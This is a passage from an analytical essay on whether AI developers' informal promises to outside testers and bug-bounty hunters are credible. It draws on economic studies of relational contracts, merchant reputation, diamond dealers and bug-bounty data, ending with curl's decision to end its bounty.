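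Suppose, in another invented example, that an evaluator's credible reports are worth $3 million more per release to a developer than its fallback, and that δ is 0.8. The developer then stands to lose $12 million by breaking its promise to let the evaluator publish. It will tolerate a critical report that costs it $1 million in sales, and may do so release after release. But if a report would delay a launch at a cost of $50 million, the same developer has a strong reason to block it. Its record on ordinary releases doesn't show that it would keep its promise when much more money was at stake. When auction prices in the peak week around Valentine's Day were unexpectedly high, the exporters and wholesalers traded fewer roses than they otherwise would have. A developer that adjusted in the same way would promise evaluators less when a launch was unusually valuable, which may be when the public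 most needs their findings.

After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, ethnic violence unexpectedly broke out in some of the growing regions but not others. Exporters in the affected areas reported that, on average, half their workers were missing. They couldn't fill all their orders and had to choose which buyers to supply. Their auction sales fell by about 50%, while deliveries to direct buyers fell by only about 16%, even though the auctions were paying more than most direct buyers. Some firms could protect deliveries by housing threatened workers in camps or hiring extra security. Among the 42 surveyed firms in the affected areas, those that sold only to direct buyers kept a much larger share of their workers than those that sold only at auction, after the researchers adjusted for differences between firms.

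A developer that suddenly lost half its security staff might make a similar choice, answering reports from the regular testers it wanted to keep before reports from strangers.

The age of a relationship mattered in a less obvious way. New relationships got fairly poor service during the violence, middle-aged ones got the best, and the oldest got somewhat worse service again. Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this with a model of learning, in which buyers don't know at first whether an exporter is reliable. If a buyer starts with a belief θ₀ that it is, and an unreliable exporter fails with probability λ each time, then after n successful deliveries the belief is

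θ₀ / (θ₀ + (1 − θ₀)(1 − λ)ⁿ)

In an invented case, a tester thinks a developer is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and an unreliable developer would cheat on one report in ten. After ten honest payments, she is 74% confident that the developer is reliable. After 30, she is 96% confident, and further payments can raise her confidence only slightly. A developer with a new program has little valuable business to protect. In the middle years, it has a lot of business to protect and can still gain more of testers' confidence. An old and trusted developer may expect testers to forgive one lapse in a crisis, and it may be right.

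The comparison is weak in one respect, because the exporters who struggled to keep their promises during the violence were sellers. A developer is more like a wholesaler that has received the goods but not yet paid for them. Customs records show shipments but not payments, so the study has little direct evidence on how often wholesalers kept the goods without paying.

### US airlines after 2008

The violence in Kenya was short, but a financial crisis can reduce the value of a relationship for years. *The Value of Relational Contracts in Outsourcing* (Gil, Kim and Zanarone, 2018) examines how the 2008 crisis affected partnerships between U.S. airlines. Major airlines pay smaller regional airlines to fly some of their routes, mostly because the regionals have lower labor costs. When bad weather leads airports to ration landing slots, the major may want its regional partner to give up a slot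 so that a more valuable flight can land, which leaves the regional with the cost of the delay.

Contracts can't cover every combination of storms and missed connections, and the official system for swapping slots is voluntary and involves no money. The majors seem to return the favor informally, by counting the canceled flights toward the minimum a regional must fly to earn its fee. On one day of rationing at New York's three main airports in February 2016, American Airlines supplied slots 195 times. It kept 84 within its own operation and gave 15 to regionals it owned, 80 to independent regional partners, and 16 to rival airlines and their partners.

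The researchers' self-enforcement condition has the same form as Levin's. The total cost of the favors that a regional might have to do on its worst day must not exceed the discounted future gain from the partnership. The researchers couldn't observe that gain, so they inferred it from the weather on the partnership's routes. A partnership that worked before the crisis despite covering many snowy or rainy routes must have been valuable enough to support many costly favors. They predicted that the major would be more likely to keep routes in such a partnership after the crisis.

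The researchers examined 6,516 combinations of major airline, regional airline and route from the fall of 2006. In the fall of 2010, the same regional was still flying the route for the same major in 59.3% of cases. In one typical version of the analysis, a partnership whose routes had 14 more inches of snow on average was 15 percentage points more likely to keep a given route. For a comparable difference in rain, the increase was 14 points. When the researchers repeated the analysis for 2003 to 2006, a period without a comparable shock, they found no consistent relationship with the weather. That makes it less likely that partnerships with snowier routes had been more durable all along.

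Weather is still a rough proxy for value. Partnerships whose routes had more freezing months on average were less likely to keep a given route. Gil and colleagues count this result in their favor because they treat freezing months as a sign of clearer skies, although it appears to contradict the prediction. A skeptic could reasonably give it less weight than they do.

The published version, *Relationships Under Stress*, emphasizes that the airlines narrowed these informal agreements after the crisis rather than ending them. They dropped routes where the relationship was worth less, until the remaining promises were credible again.

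The same arithmetic applies to a bounty program in a slump. If the report's value and the fallback in the first example both fell by 40%, to $36,000 and $9,000, each honored deal would bring the developer only $2,000 more than its fallback, and the smallest sufficient δ would rise from 0.56 to 0.93. The developer could lower its rewards for future reports, reduce the program's scope or stop accepting new hunters. These changes would disappoint people, but they would break no promise if announced in advance. Hunters have more reason to worry about a developer that has lost much of its revenue and still advertises the old rewards. If the developer might go bankrupt within the year, its actual δ also falls, because later encounters are less likely to happen.

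Sometimes a company stops relying on the promise and brings the work in-house. Malcomson recounts how General Motors signed a ten-year deal with the car-body maker Fisher Body in 1919. GM later wanted Fisher to build a plant next to one of its own, but Fisher refused, and GM eventually took over the company. On one interpretation, which other economists dispute, the investment had become too large for an informal promise to protect. An AI developer can similarly hire its best outside testers, but they would then lose the independence that made their reports believable.

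### Objections

One complaint about the theory is that it permits too much. If δ is close to 1, the folk theorem implies that almost any arrangement can last if it leaves both sides better off than separating. A program that pays little can last as well as one that pays generously. So can a situation in which hunters send nothing because they expect no payment, and the developer would pay nothing if they sent something. Meeting the condition therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer will pay. Published reward tables and a visible record of payments help, because they give both sides the same expectation. The condition is more useful for ruling promises out. For example, if only the two of them are involved, a selfish developer will not pay $25,000 to a hunter whose δ is 0.2, whatever each expects of the other.

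Another problem is that the hunter in the example may not carry out her threat to leave forever, because leaving costs her $15,000 per report. If the developer offers a fresh start a month later, she may well accept, and a developer that expects her to accept has little to fear from the threat. She can solve this by demanding a payment before she sends another report. If δ is 0.8, the developer saves $25,000 by cheating her today, and a payment of a little over $31,000 would cancel that gain. The developer would rather pay than lose her, because the resumed relationship would be worth $100,000 to it at that point.

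Whether she can hold out for that much depends on her bargaining position. A hunter with rent due next week may settle for an apology, in which case the promise was never worth much. *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (Miller, Olsen and Watson, 2020) models this kind of bargaining in relationships that also have a long-term contract.

Finally, many people keep promises because they think they should, as Macaulay's purchasing agent did. The staff who run bounty programs are often security researchers and would be ashamed to cheat a colleague. Their decency makes the developer more reliable than the arithmetic implies, and for a $500 bounty it may be all a tester needs. Their decency is less dependable when the stakes are high, because lawyers and executives who have never met the tester may then take over the decision.

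The rose study gives some reason to doubt that loyalty explains everything. If exporters had protected their buyers mainly out of friendship, the oldest partners should have received the best service during the violence, and they didn't. Still, companies pay strangers whom they never expect to hear from again, and a condition that covers only two parties can't explain why. Some of those companies are honest, and others probably pay because the stranger knows other hunters.

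## How news of a broken promise reaches other testers

If a developer cheats one outside tester, others who hear about it may also stop sending reports. Economists call this collective or multilateral punishment. Losing one tester's reports is rarely enough to deter a large company from cheating, so most of the threat has to come from testers it hasn't cheated.

### What a whole program is worth

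In the earlier example of a $25,000 bounty, each honored deal left the developer $20,000 better off than its fallback. If its program receives 40 valid reports each period, it gains $800,000 per period. The student who found one flaw over the summer had a δ of 0.2, because she would probably never come back. But somebody else will send a report next period, so the program as a whole might have a δ of 0.9. Its future gains are then worth nine times one period's gain, or $7.2 million.

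Refusing to pay the student saves the developer $25,000, about 0.35% of the program's $7.2 million value. The developer loses overall if refusing drives away hunters who would have supplied more than that share. Permanently losing one hunter who sends a valid report every seven periods is about enough to cancel the savings. If the hunters who left came back after one period, about 3.5% of all hunters would have to leave to cancel it.

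| What the developer does | What it saves | Share of the program's value that must leave to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses one $25,000 bounty | $25,000 | 0.35% |
| Refuses one $172,000 bounty, the most OpenAI now offers | $172,000 | 2.4% |
| Refuses all 40 bounties in a period | $1 million | 14% |
| Suppresses a report that would cost a launch $50 million | $50 million | 694%, which is impossible |

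A program loses even the smaller shares of its value only if someone recognizes the refusal as a breach and tells other hunters, who must then believe it and care enough to leave. Suppose hunters recognize one dishonest refusal in five and complain publicly about half of those. Each complaint reaches hunters who supply 30% of the program's value, and a tenth of them leave. On average, a dishonest refusal then costs the developer 0.3% of the program's value, or $21,600, which leaves it $3,400 better off than if it had paid. If each complaint reached hunters who supply 60% of the value, cheating would cost $43,200, and the developer would do better to pay.

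### Why people who weren't cheated would leave

In the example, a hunter who boycotts a developer gives up $15,000 per report, perhaps for the sake of someone she has never met. The economic historian Avner Greif worked out how self-interest alone could lead people to join such a boycott. He studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from North Africa who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Old Cairo might send goods to an agent in Palermo, who could sell them, report a lower price than he got and pocket the difference.

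In Greif's model, merchants expect that nobody will hire an agent known to have cheated. Such an agent has little future business to lose, so he will cheat again in situations where an agent with a clean record would not. Each merchant is therefore better off hiring someone else, even if he doesn't care about the victim. If merchants expected only the victim and his friends to react, the cheat would still have plenty of business to lose, and other merchants could safely keep hiring him.

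The same reasoning applies to the student. If she expects other hunters to abandon a developer that cheats, she should leave too, because the developer would then lose only her future reports by refusing to pay her, and they are worth too little to deter it. If she expects the others to stay, the developer still has most of its $7.2 million to lose, and she can keep reporting. Either expectation tends to come true because hunters act on it. Hunters therefore need to know how other hunters will react, as well as what the developer did.

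Historians disagree about whether the Maghribi traders punished cheats collectively. The evidence comes from hundreds of letters and other papers that survived in the storeroom of a synagogue in Old Cairo. In one letter from 1055, Abun ben Zedaka of Jerusalem complained that people were accusing him of taking a Maghribi elder's money, and that his correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters. Greif takes this as a case of merchants shunning an embezzler.

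Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, object that the money may have had nothing to do with trade. They also note that Abun named only one merchant who had stopped writing to him, and that the two were doing business again within four years. In their translation, the accusations came up in a "court", which suggests that the law was involved as well as gossip. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replies that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any hall where people gathered. Greif also cites another letter, in which Abun wrote that nobody "in these lands" would go into partnership with him.

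Around 1040, a merchant in Old Cairo accused his Tunisian agent, Yahya, of keeping the money from a sale. After appealing to a court several times without result, the merchant threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. Yahya wrote that people had turned hostile and that those who owed him money were withholding it. Greif's critics attribute the hostility to a separate matter involving the estate of Yahya's father. The leader of the North African Jews comforted Yahya by telling him that the accuser had a reputation for making false claims.

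Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the Maghribi traders relied on courts much as European merchants did. Greif counters that the works they cite contain only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim ones. In an earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), Greif had noted that most of Edwards and Ogilvie's examples came from the compulsory procedures for settling dead traders' estates.

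Greif seems to have the stronger argument about courts, but the critics are right that the letters rarely show punishment spreading beyond a few towns. The critics place the clearest cases somewhere between a quarrel of two people and a boycott by the whole group. The published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* acknowledges that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements.

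A network like that would be enough for an ordinary bounty. If the prospect of losing 0.35% of a program's value can deter a false refusal, a few dozen hunters who talk to one another can protect a stranger. Greif adds that the traders didn't all have to hear of every breach, as long as they could find out before hiring an agent and had a reason to ask. A hunter does much the same by looking up a developer's record before spending a month on its systems.

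### How diamond dealers settled who had cheated

Gossip is often wrong or disputed, and Edwards and Ogilvie doubt that traders could have based a boycott on it. One Palermo merchant told his partner that if he had listened to what people said, he would never have entered the partnership. Diamond dealers in New York dealt with this problem by letting a committee decide who was at fault.

*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes New York's Diamond Dealers Club, which then had about 2,000 members. They often sold stones on credit, and a handshake with the words "mazel and broche" was binding. Members had to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of a court. They filed about 150 complaints a year, of which 30 to 40 reached a judgment.

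If the loser of an arbitration paid promptly, the club officially kept the dispute secret. If he hadn't paid within ten working days, it posted the decision and his picture in the club rooms and informed the other exchanges in the world federation, which had 20 members. Most dealers traded abroad and needed those exchanges. Other dealers didn't have to work out who was right, because the arbitrators had already decided and anyone could see whether the loser had paid.

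The club also punished false accusations. One dealer accused another of stealing a stone, then remembered where he had put it himself. The arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologize publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity. They suspended members more often than they expelled them, because an expelled dealer may feel he has nothing left to lose and take the club to court.

AI testers would find the diamond dealers' system hard to copy because many bounty hunters know one another only by screen name. Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, argues that family and religion did much to keep dealers honest. Dealers stayed honest up to their last sale so that their children could inherit the business, and ultra-Orthodox dealers who cheated would have risked their place in their community. By 2006 about 15% of the diamond club's members were Indian, disproportionately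 from one close-knit Jain community, so the religion itself probably mattered less than the strength of the group's ties.

The club could also threaten to exclude a cheat because he needed his membership, but a developer doesn't belong to any association of testers. A dealer who avoided one cheat still had about 2,000 people to trade with. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so an evaluator that boycotts one gives up a large part of its work.

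### Fixed identities in the laboratory

An experiment can separate the effect of reputation from the effects of friendship, law and religion, which is hard to do with records from real markets. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004), volunteers played employers and workers for real money. Each market had seven employers and ten workers and ran for 15 periods. An employer offered a wage and asked for a level of effort between 1 and 10. Higher effort earned the employer more but cost the worker money. In the versions relevant here, nobody enforced the request, so a worker could accept a high wage and then choose an effort of 1.

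In one version of the experiment, players kept the same identification numbers throughout, so an employer could find a good worker again. In another, the researchers reshuffled the numbers every period. Workers put in roughly twice as much effort when the numbers stayed the same. Employers made most of their offers privately to particular workers, split the gains about equally with them, and stopped hiring those who gave low effort.

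Nobody in this market could gossip, so an employer learned only how its own workers had behaved. Brown and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for the two-person threat but none for a boycott by strangers. Their result also suggests that the two conflict, because people who could rely on long relationships moved most of their business into private deals, which outsiders can't observe. OpenAI's move to an ongoing, private biology bounty has the same drawback, since outsiders will learn less about whether OpenAI grants its discretionary awards.

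### How secrecy stops the news

The Diamond Dealers Club kept a dispute secret only if the losing member paid what he owed. A tester's NDA usually has no such condition, so it still binds her after the developer has cheated her.

Other testers can judge a complaint only if they know what the developer promised, what the tester delivered and how the developer responded. An NDA like the one in OpenAI's original biology bounty can hide most of this. A participant who felt cheated could perhaps have said that she was unhappy, but readers couldn't have known whether she had been cheated or had sent in a useless prompt and resented its rejection.

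Hunters in public programs can speak more freely, but timing can still be a problem. If a developer rejects a report and hasn't yet agreed to disclosure, the hunter can complain about the rejection without describing the flaw, but few people will be persuaded. If she describes the flaw to prove her point, she breaks the rules and may put users at risk, and the developer can present itself as the victim.

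Secrecy also hurts honest developers. A company that has paid every private award in full can't easily prove it if the winners aren't allowed to talk, so new testers won't trust it much more than a company that cheats.

A tester who can't speak publicly about a broken promise can still stop working with the developer, and others may notice. Malcomson mentions that firms may be wary of a company whose earlier partnerships ended for no apparent business reason. If a respected evaluator had tested every model from one developer and then skipped two in a row, other evaluators would wonder why, though the evaluator might just have been short of staff. Some evaluators negotiate the right to state publicly which access a developer refused, and others can learn much more from such a statement than from silence.

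### Promises that people read differently

Even without an NDA, other testers can't punish a breach if they don't agree that there was one. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, distinguish two problems with informal agreements: credibility, or whether people believe the other side will keep its promise, and clarity, or whether they understand what the promise is. Economists have mostly studied credibility, but a company that fully intends to keep its promise can still fall out with a partner who understood it differently.

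Clear rules matter even more when many hunters must act together to punish a developer. A hunter and a developer who have worked together for three years may both know that "high severity" means access to other customers' data, but a stranger reading about their dispute has only the published rules. Anyone with access to the same model could check a complaint about the 50% threshold in OpenAI's safety bounty. But if the company rejects a report for lack of "plausible and material harm", readers will judge the dispute by what they already thought of the company. In the earlier arithmetic, if only a third of the hunters who heard a complaint agreed that it described a breach, the expected cost of cheating would fall from $21,600 to $7,200.

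Diamond dealers put terms in writing when a handshake would have made it too easy to make excuses. A buyer who made an offer sealed the stone in an envelope, wrote the terms on it and signed across the seal. The offer normally stood until one o'clock the next day. A buyer who regretted it could have avoided the seller until it expired, and nobody could have proved he did so on purpose. So the club let the seller write an acceptance on the envelope and have a director certify the time. Bernstein explains the written form as a remedy for a weakness in relying on reputation, since this kind of evasion was hard to detect. Anthropic's promise to acknowledge reports within three business days is also easy to check, whereas a promise to review an evaluator's text "promptly" would not be, because it sets no deadline.

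Sometimes the promise is clear but only one side knows why it wasn't kept. Li and Matouschek (2013) model this in *Managing Conflicts in Relational Contracts*. In each period, only the manager learns how costly it would be to pay the worker. In a real emergency, both might be better off if the manager skipped the payment and the worker forgave it. But the worker can't tell an emergency from an excuse, and if he always forgave, the manager would always claim an emergency. Under the best agreement they can reach, the worker responds to missed payments by working less. Effort and profits decline gradually during the conflict, then recover at once when it ends.

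A developer that receives many worthless reports might honestly need three months to judge a good one. Testers can't see the backlog, so some will start sending their best work elsewhere. They would be right to do so, because otherwise any developer could use a backlog as an excuse for delay. But testers don't need to leave for good, and a developer that clears its backlog and pays what it owes should be able to win them back.

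### The finding that would stop a launch

Faster news and clearer rules would do much to protect a $25,000 bounty, but much less to protect an evaluator whose report could cost the developer $50 million on a launch. The bounty program's future is worth $7.2 million to the developer, and the evaluator's future reports, in the last section's example, were worth another $12 million. If the evaluator and every bounty hunter left forever, the developer would lose $19.2 million and still be $30.8 million better off for having suppressed the report. The threat of losing the bounty program alone would be enough to deter suppression only if δ were above 0.98, instead of 0.9.

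Reputation among testers therefore protects routine payments much better than the rare finding that matters most. But this calculation leaves out customers, employees and regulators, who may also react and can cost a developer far more. Suppose public exposure of the suppressed report would cost the developer $250 million in total. The developer should then publish if it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in five. Exposure several years later would deter it less, because the company discounts distant losses and the executives who made the decision may have left by then.

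Customers are the largest potential loss, but they will probably react more to some dangers than to others. A bank will reconsider its contract if it learns that a developer hid a flaw that exposed the bank's data. It has less reason to leave over a report that the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, since the bank would bear almost none of that harm. Many customers would object anyway, but switching is expensive and a rival's model might have the same problem.

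Employees are better placed to know what happened. Some joined to work on safety and may quit, and a team of experienced researchers may take a year to replace. Employees may also tell a journalist, though they have their own confidentiality agreements and often a lot of company stock. Regulators can be a stronger threat where the law lets them demand documents and impose fines, because they don't have to wait for a rumor.

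A serious finding is also harder to hide than an unpaid bounty. One employee can close a bounty hunter's report, and perhaps nobody else will see it. A report that might delay a launch goes to engineers, lawyers and executives, any of whom could tell someone outside the company. The developer's risk of exposure depends largely on how many people saw the report before anyone decided to suppress it.

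## What long-running bug bounty programs show

Bug hunters have kept sending reports to software companies for about three decades, so most companies must pay often enough to make the work worthwhile. It is harder to show that companies pay because they fear losing hunters. Researchers have measured what hunters want and how many reports they send, but have rarely measured what hunters do after a company cheats them.

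### From Netscape to the platforms

Netscape, which made an early web browser, started the first well-known bounty program in 1995. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, began paying for serious flaws in 2004, followed by Google in 2010, Facebook in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013. The Pentagon announced a program in March 2016. Google now runs several, and in 2023 it paid about $10 million to 632 people in 68 countries.

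Many companies use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which publishes their rules, passes on reports and handles payments. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) reports that payments through HackerOne reached $100 million in May 2020, half of it from the previous year. The vast majority of bug hunters worked part time, and 27% were full-time students.

An early study suggests that companies had a financial reason to keep these programs going. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013). SecurityWeek reported that the researchers estimated bounties to be two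 to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts to find the flaws.

If that is even roughly right, Google gained far more from each honored deal than it would have from hiring people instead, and endangering the program to save $1,160 would have been foolish. But the estimate doesn't show how hunters would have reacted if Google had cheated one of them. Such cost comparisons can also omit a large expense. Sridhar and Ng describe a later analysis that put the average program's cost at $85,000 a year for 156 flaws, without counting the staff time spent sorting good reports from bad ones.

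### What hunters say they want

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 hunters in 2019 to list everything that affected their decisions, then reduced the answers to 54 factors. Another 159 hunters rated each factor. The researchers also interviewed 24 hunters from the two surveys to learn their reasons.

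From the ratings they estimated a worth, π, for each factor. The chance that a hunter prefers factor j to factor k is

π_j / (π_j + π_k)

Bug hunters valued money most among ten benefits of bug hunting, with a worth score of 0.191, followed by learning at 0.170. Earning a reputation ranked ninth, at 0.048. These scores imply that about 80% of hunters would choose money over reputation in a direct comparison.

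When hunters chose between programs, scope mattered most, because having more systems to examine gives them more chances to find something. Expected rewards came next. The worst problems were slow or missing answers and disappointing decisions, such as a company paying less than the hunter expected. In the first survey, 30 of the 56 hunters brought up poor responsiveness without prompting. Five of the 24 interviewees suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying. One said a company would ask for more information, fix the flaw in the meantime, lower its severity and then stop answering.

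The low rank of reputation refers to the hunter's own standing, such as her points on a platform, so it doesn't show that reputation does little to keep companies honest. The hunters also rated a program's reputation for being pleasant to work with, which came sixth among 15 reasons for choosing a program, with a worth of 0.086.

Even that figure may be too low, because a hunter who distrusts a company also expects less money from it. If a company advertises $10,000 but pays for only half of valid reports, she can expect $5,000 per valid report, the same as from a reliable company that advertises $5,000. She might say in a survey that she cares about the reward, even though she is judging whether the company pays.

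Hunters may also want a reputation for its practical benefits. Nine interviewees said that companies don't take hunters seriously without one, and five said that it helped them get invitations to private programs. So a hunter who ranks reputation near the bottom may still protect hers carefully.

The survey probably understates how badly some companies behave, because the researchers recruited many respondents by contacting people who had recently published a report. Someone who had quit in disgust a year earlier would probably not have taken part.

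### What a platform lets hunters see

A hunter who works alone knows how a company treated her and perhaps a few friends. On a platform, she can look up many companies before choosing one. A program's page may show how quickly the company responds and how much it usually pays. Hunters can also post reviews of programs and read published reports, including some of the messages between the company and the hunter. Ten of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees used published reports to judge a program, including one who wanted to see "how they communicate with the researcher".

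Bug bounty statistics measure a company's speed much better than its honesty. A company that falsely rejects a report within an hour improves its average response time, and the rejection doesn't lower its average bounty if that average covers only paid reports. If the company calls the report a duplicate, readers can't tell from the statistics whether it was.

Some companies address false claims of duplication by adding the second hunter to the original report, so that she can see that someone else reported the bug first. Four interviewees said this reassured them that the company wasn't lying, even though they received no money.

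Many programs also reveal little. When Maillart, Zhao and colleagues collected data for *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), 35 of HackerOne's public programs published detailed reward information and 45 did not. Private programs are even less visible, and they made up 79% of HackerOne's programs in the latest figures available to Sridhar and Ng.

If a bug hunter and a company disagree, the hunter can ask the platform to mediate. Its staff may explain to a manager why a flaw is dangerous, which helps when the manager misunderstood the report. But the platform generally can't overrule the company's final decision. Eight of the interviewees viewed mediation negatively and five positively. Four thought platforms favored the companies because the companies pay them. One interviewee could ask for updates only every two weeks and saw no sign that anything was happening.

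The diamond dealers' arbitrators, by contrast, could order a member to pay. Akgul and colleagues suggest that platforms publish regular reports on how mediation ends and consider insurance that would pay a hunter when a company rejects the mediator's view. A platform that had to pay such claims would have good reason to drop companies that often cheated.

A more recent study, *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), looked for unfairness in companies' decisions by analyzing 9,942 published reports from 316 programs. It found preliminary evidence that reviewers may not always be entirely objective. Published reports are unlikely to reveal deliberate cheating, though, because a company usually has some say over what becomes public and would have little reason to release correspondence showing that it had cheated a hunter.

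### Whether hunters leave companies that treat them badly

The large studies of bounty records show how the number of reports changes with a program's age, its rewards and, in one study, its speed. They don't track what individual hunters do after a late or refused payment.

Zhao, Grossklags and Liu (2015) studied public data from HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform that has since closed. They found that many organizations on HackerOne were receiving fewer reports over time, and that those that paid more tended to receive more reports. Higher pay may not be the cause, since a famous company may pay well and also attract hunters who want its name on their résumés.

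Maillart and colleagues found that discoveries in the typical HackerOne program peaked soon after launch and then fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, a program receives about a third as many valid reports in its sixteenth week as in its first, and about a fifth as many after a year. By then, the easy flaws are gone, and each hunter has the skills to find only some of those that remain.

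Companies paid more for later discoveries, but not enough to make up for how much harder they were to find. Maillart and colleagues estimated that a hunter's expected payoff falls by about 65% between her first and tenth discoveries if she stays with one program, but rises by about 55% if she spreads her work over many. These figures don't account for the time she spends. Existing programs also received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month for each new program that opened that month.

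Hunters often leave honest companies because they have run out of flaws to find, which makes the threat of leaving weaker than it looks. A hunter who expects to find only one more flaw in a company's systems has a low δ there, however well the company has treated her. If she leaves in anger, neither the company nor other hunters can easily tell her departure from an ordinary one. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to recruit new hunters instead of trying harder to keep the old ones, since newcomers bring different skills. A company that follows this advice has less to fear from losing any one hunter, so its honesty depends more on what newcomers can learn about it.

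Sridhar and Ng come closest to testing whether promptness matters. They analyzed more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programs between 2014 and 2020. In a simple comparison, companies that took longer to resolve reports received slightly more of them, probably because companies that receive many reports fall behind.

To reduce this problem, Sridhar and Ng used each company's resolution time from three months earlier. When they also controlled for lasting differences between programs, a company that took 30 days longer to resolve reports received about one fewer valid report a month. That would be a serious penalty, since the median program received four. But the result was not statistically significant, and the margin of error runs from nearly three fewer reports to almost one more. The data are therefore compatible with hunters punishing slow companies severely or not caring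 at all. Resolution time is also an imperfect measure, since a company can pay promptly and repair the flaw months later.

Their other results show that this evidence is fragile. The published article finds no significant effect of new programs on how many reports existing programs receive. Sridhar's earlier thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, found that new programs reduced that number, as Maillart and colleagues had. Neither version could fully account for scope or the severity of the flaws.

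The strongest evidence about cause and effect concerns how much programs pay. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the flaws that hunters reported before and after the increase, using data on 957 flaws found by 487 people in 2023 and 2024. Most of the researchers were at Google.

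After Google raised the rewards in one of its bug bounty programs, valid reports rose by 37%, from about 35 a month to 48, but the researchers couldn't rule out other causes for the overall rise. The evidence that higher rewards made a difference was stronger for the most valuable reports. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7, and reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems rose by three a month. Two other Google programs that had not raised their rewards saw no significant change. Another event in the same months could still explain the increases, but the researchers knew of no major change at competing programs, and they ended the study before AI tools for finding bugs became widespread.

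The two studies agree fairly well on how hunters as a whole respond to higher bounties. Sridhar and Ng estimated that a 10% increase in bounties brings between 1% and 2% more valid reports, and Wang and colleagues put it at about 2%. For reports of exceptional quality, Wang and colleagues estimated an increase of about 13%, though with a wide margin of error. Experienced hunters turned to harder targets, and a small group of very productive newcomers joined. Wang and colleagues think the newcomers may have come from other companies' programs, but they had no data on this and knew of no study of how hunters move between companies.

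Hunters can spend months looking for a serious flaw, and Google's reviewers decide the final reward only afterward. Hunters who changed their plans in 2024 must have expected Google to pay close to its new prices, and it did, raising the average reward per flaw from about $1,500 to $4,200. This is good evidence that hunters will rely on a discretionary promise from a company with a long record of paying. It can't show what would have happened if Google had had a bad record, because its record didn't change during the study.

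The most direct evidence that bad treatment drives hunters away comes from hunters themselves. Akgul and colleagues first asked separately why hunters leave programs and what problems they face, then merged the two lists because the answers overlapped so much. Two interviewees said they might not report a flaw if they expected an argument about scope. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 top researchers, cited by Sridhar and Ng, nearly a quarter had withheld a flaw because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. Companies can't count the reports they never receive, so they may underestimate how much their conduct discourages reporting.

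A convincing study would need payment delays unrelated to the company's workload or character. For example, if a payment provider failed for three months at some companies but not others, researchers could see which bug hunters came back.

### Hunters who abuse the programs

Companies have reason to distrust hunters too. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programs on HackerOne engaged 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but received about ten times as many invalid reports. Nine of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees partly blamed hunters for poor communication. One admitted sometimes forgetting to read a program's whole scope. Others described copying an attack from a published report and trying it on one company after another. This can uncover real flaws, but when many people do it at once, companies receive many duplicate reports.

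A hunter can also sell a serious flaw elsewhere or exploit it. Exploit brokers, who buy flaws to resell, often offer far more than bounty programs, though only for a narrow range of flaws. One interviewee said that exploiting a flaw became more tempting after a frustrating experience with a program. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has suggested that hunters weigh a bounty against what criminals would pay. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about two fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries. This is consistent with Stamos's suggestion, but the estimate is imprecise, and financial companies may simply have better security.

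Bug bounty platforms try to protect companies from bad reports by scoring hunters. Hunters with good scores are invited to private programs, which gives them a reason to keep their scores high and spares the companies most of the bad reports. But a newcomer needs valid reports to earn a score, and companies may not take her first ones seriously.

### The flood of machine-written reports

In 2025, language models made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. Wang and colleagues describe an influx of these reports, often called "slop", that sometimes overwhelmed the people checking them.

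One well-known victim was curl, a free program that software of all kinds uses to transfer data. Its developers had run a bounty with HackerOne since April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), project leader Daniel Stenberg announced on January 26 that it would stop at the end of the month. He had tried milder measures first, according to the Linux news site LWN. He required people to declare on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning people didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

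A ban or public shaming works only on someone who wants to keep using the same name. Someone with a disposable account is like a worker in the laboratory market whose ID number changed every period. She has little to gain from future dealings under any one name (her δ is close to zero), so the chance of a reward was almost the only thing the curl developers could take from her.

Ending the reward might work better. Suppose a machine-written report costs 50 cents to produce and has one chance in a thousand of earning a $1,000 bounty. The sender can expect to earn $1 per report on average, twice what it costs. But if the project spends $200 worth of review time on each report, it spends an average of $200,000 to find one valid flaw. Without the bounty, the sender has no financial reason to send the report.

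Ending the bounty also means that people who use AI well no longer get paid. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes, according to a press account quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Some of those people will probably keep reporting for free, since bounty hunters as a whole respond weakly to money. But at Google, the number of top reports depended much more on rewards, so curl may lose more of those. This remains uncertain because the studies of rewards compared higher and lower bounties and didn't test what happens when bounties end.

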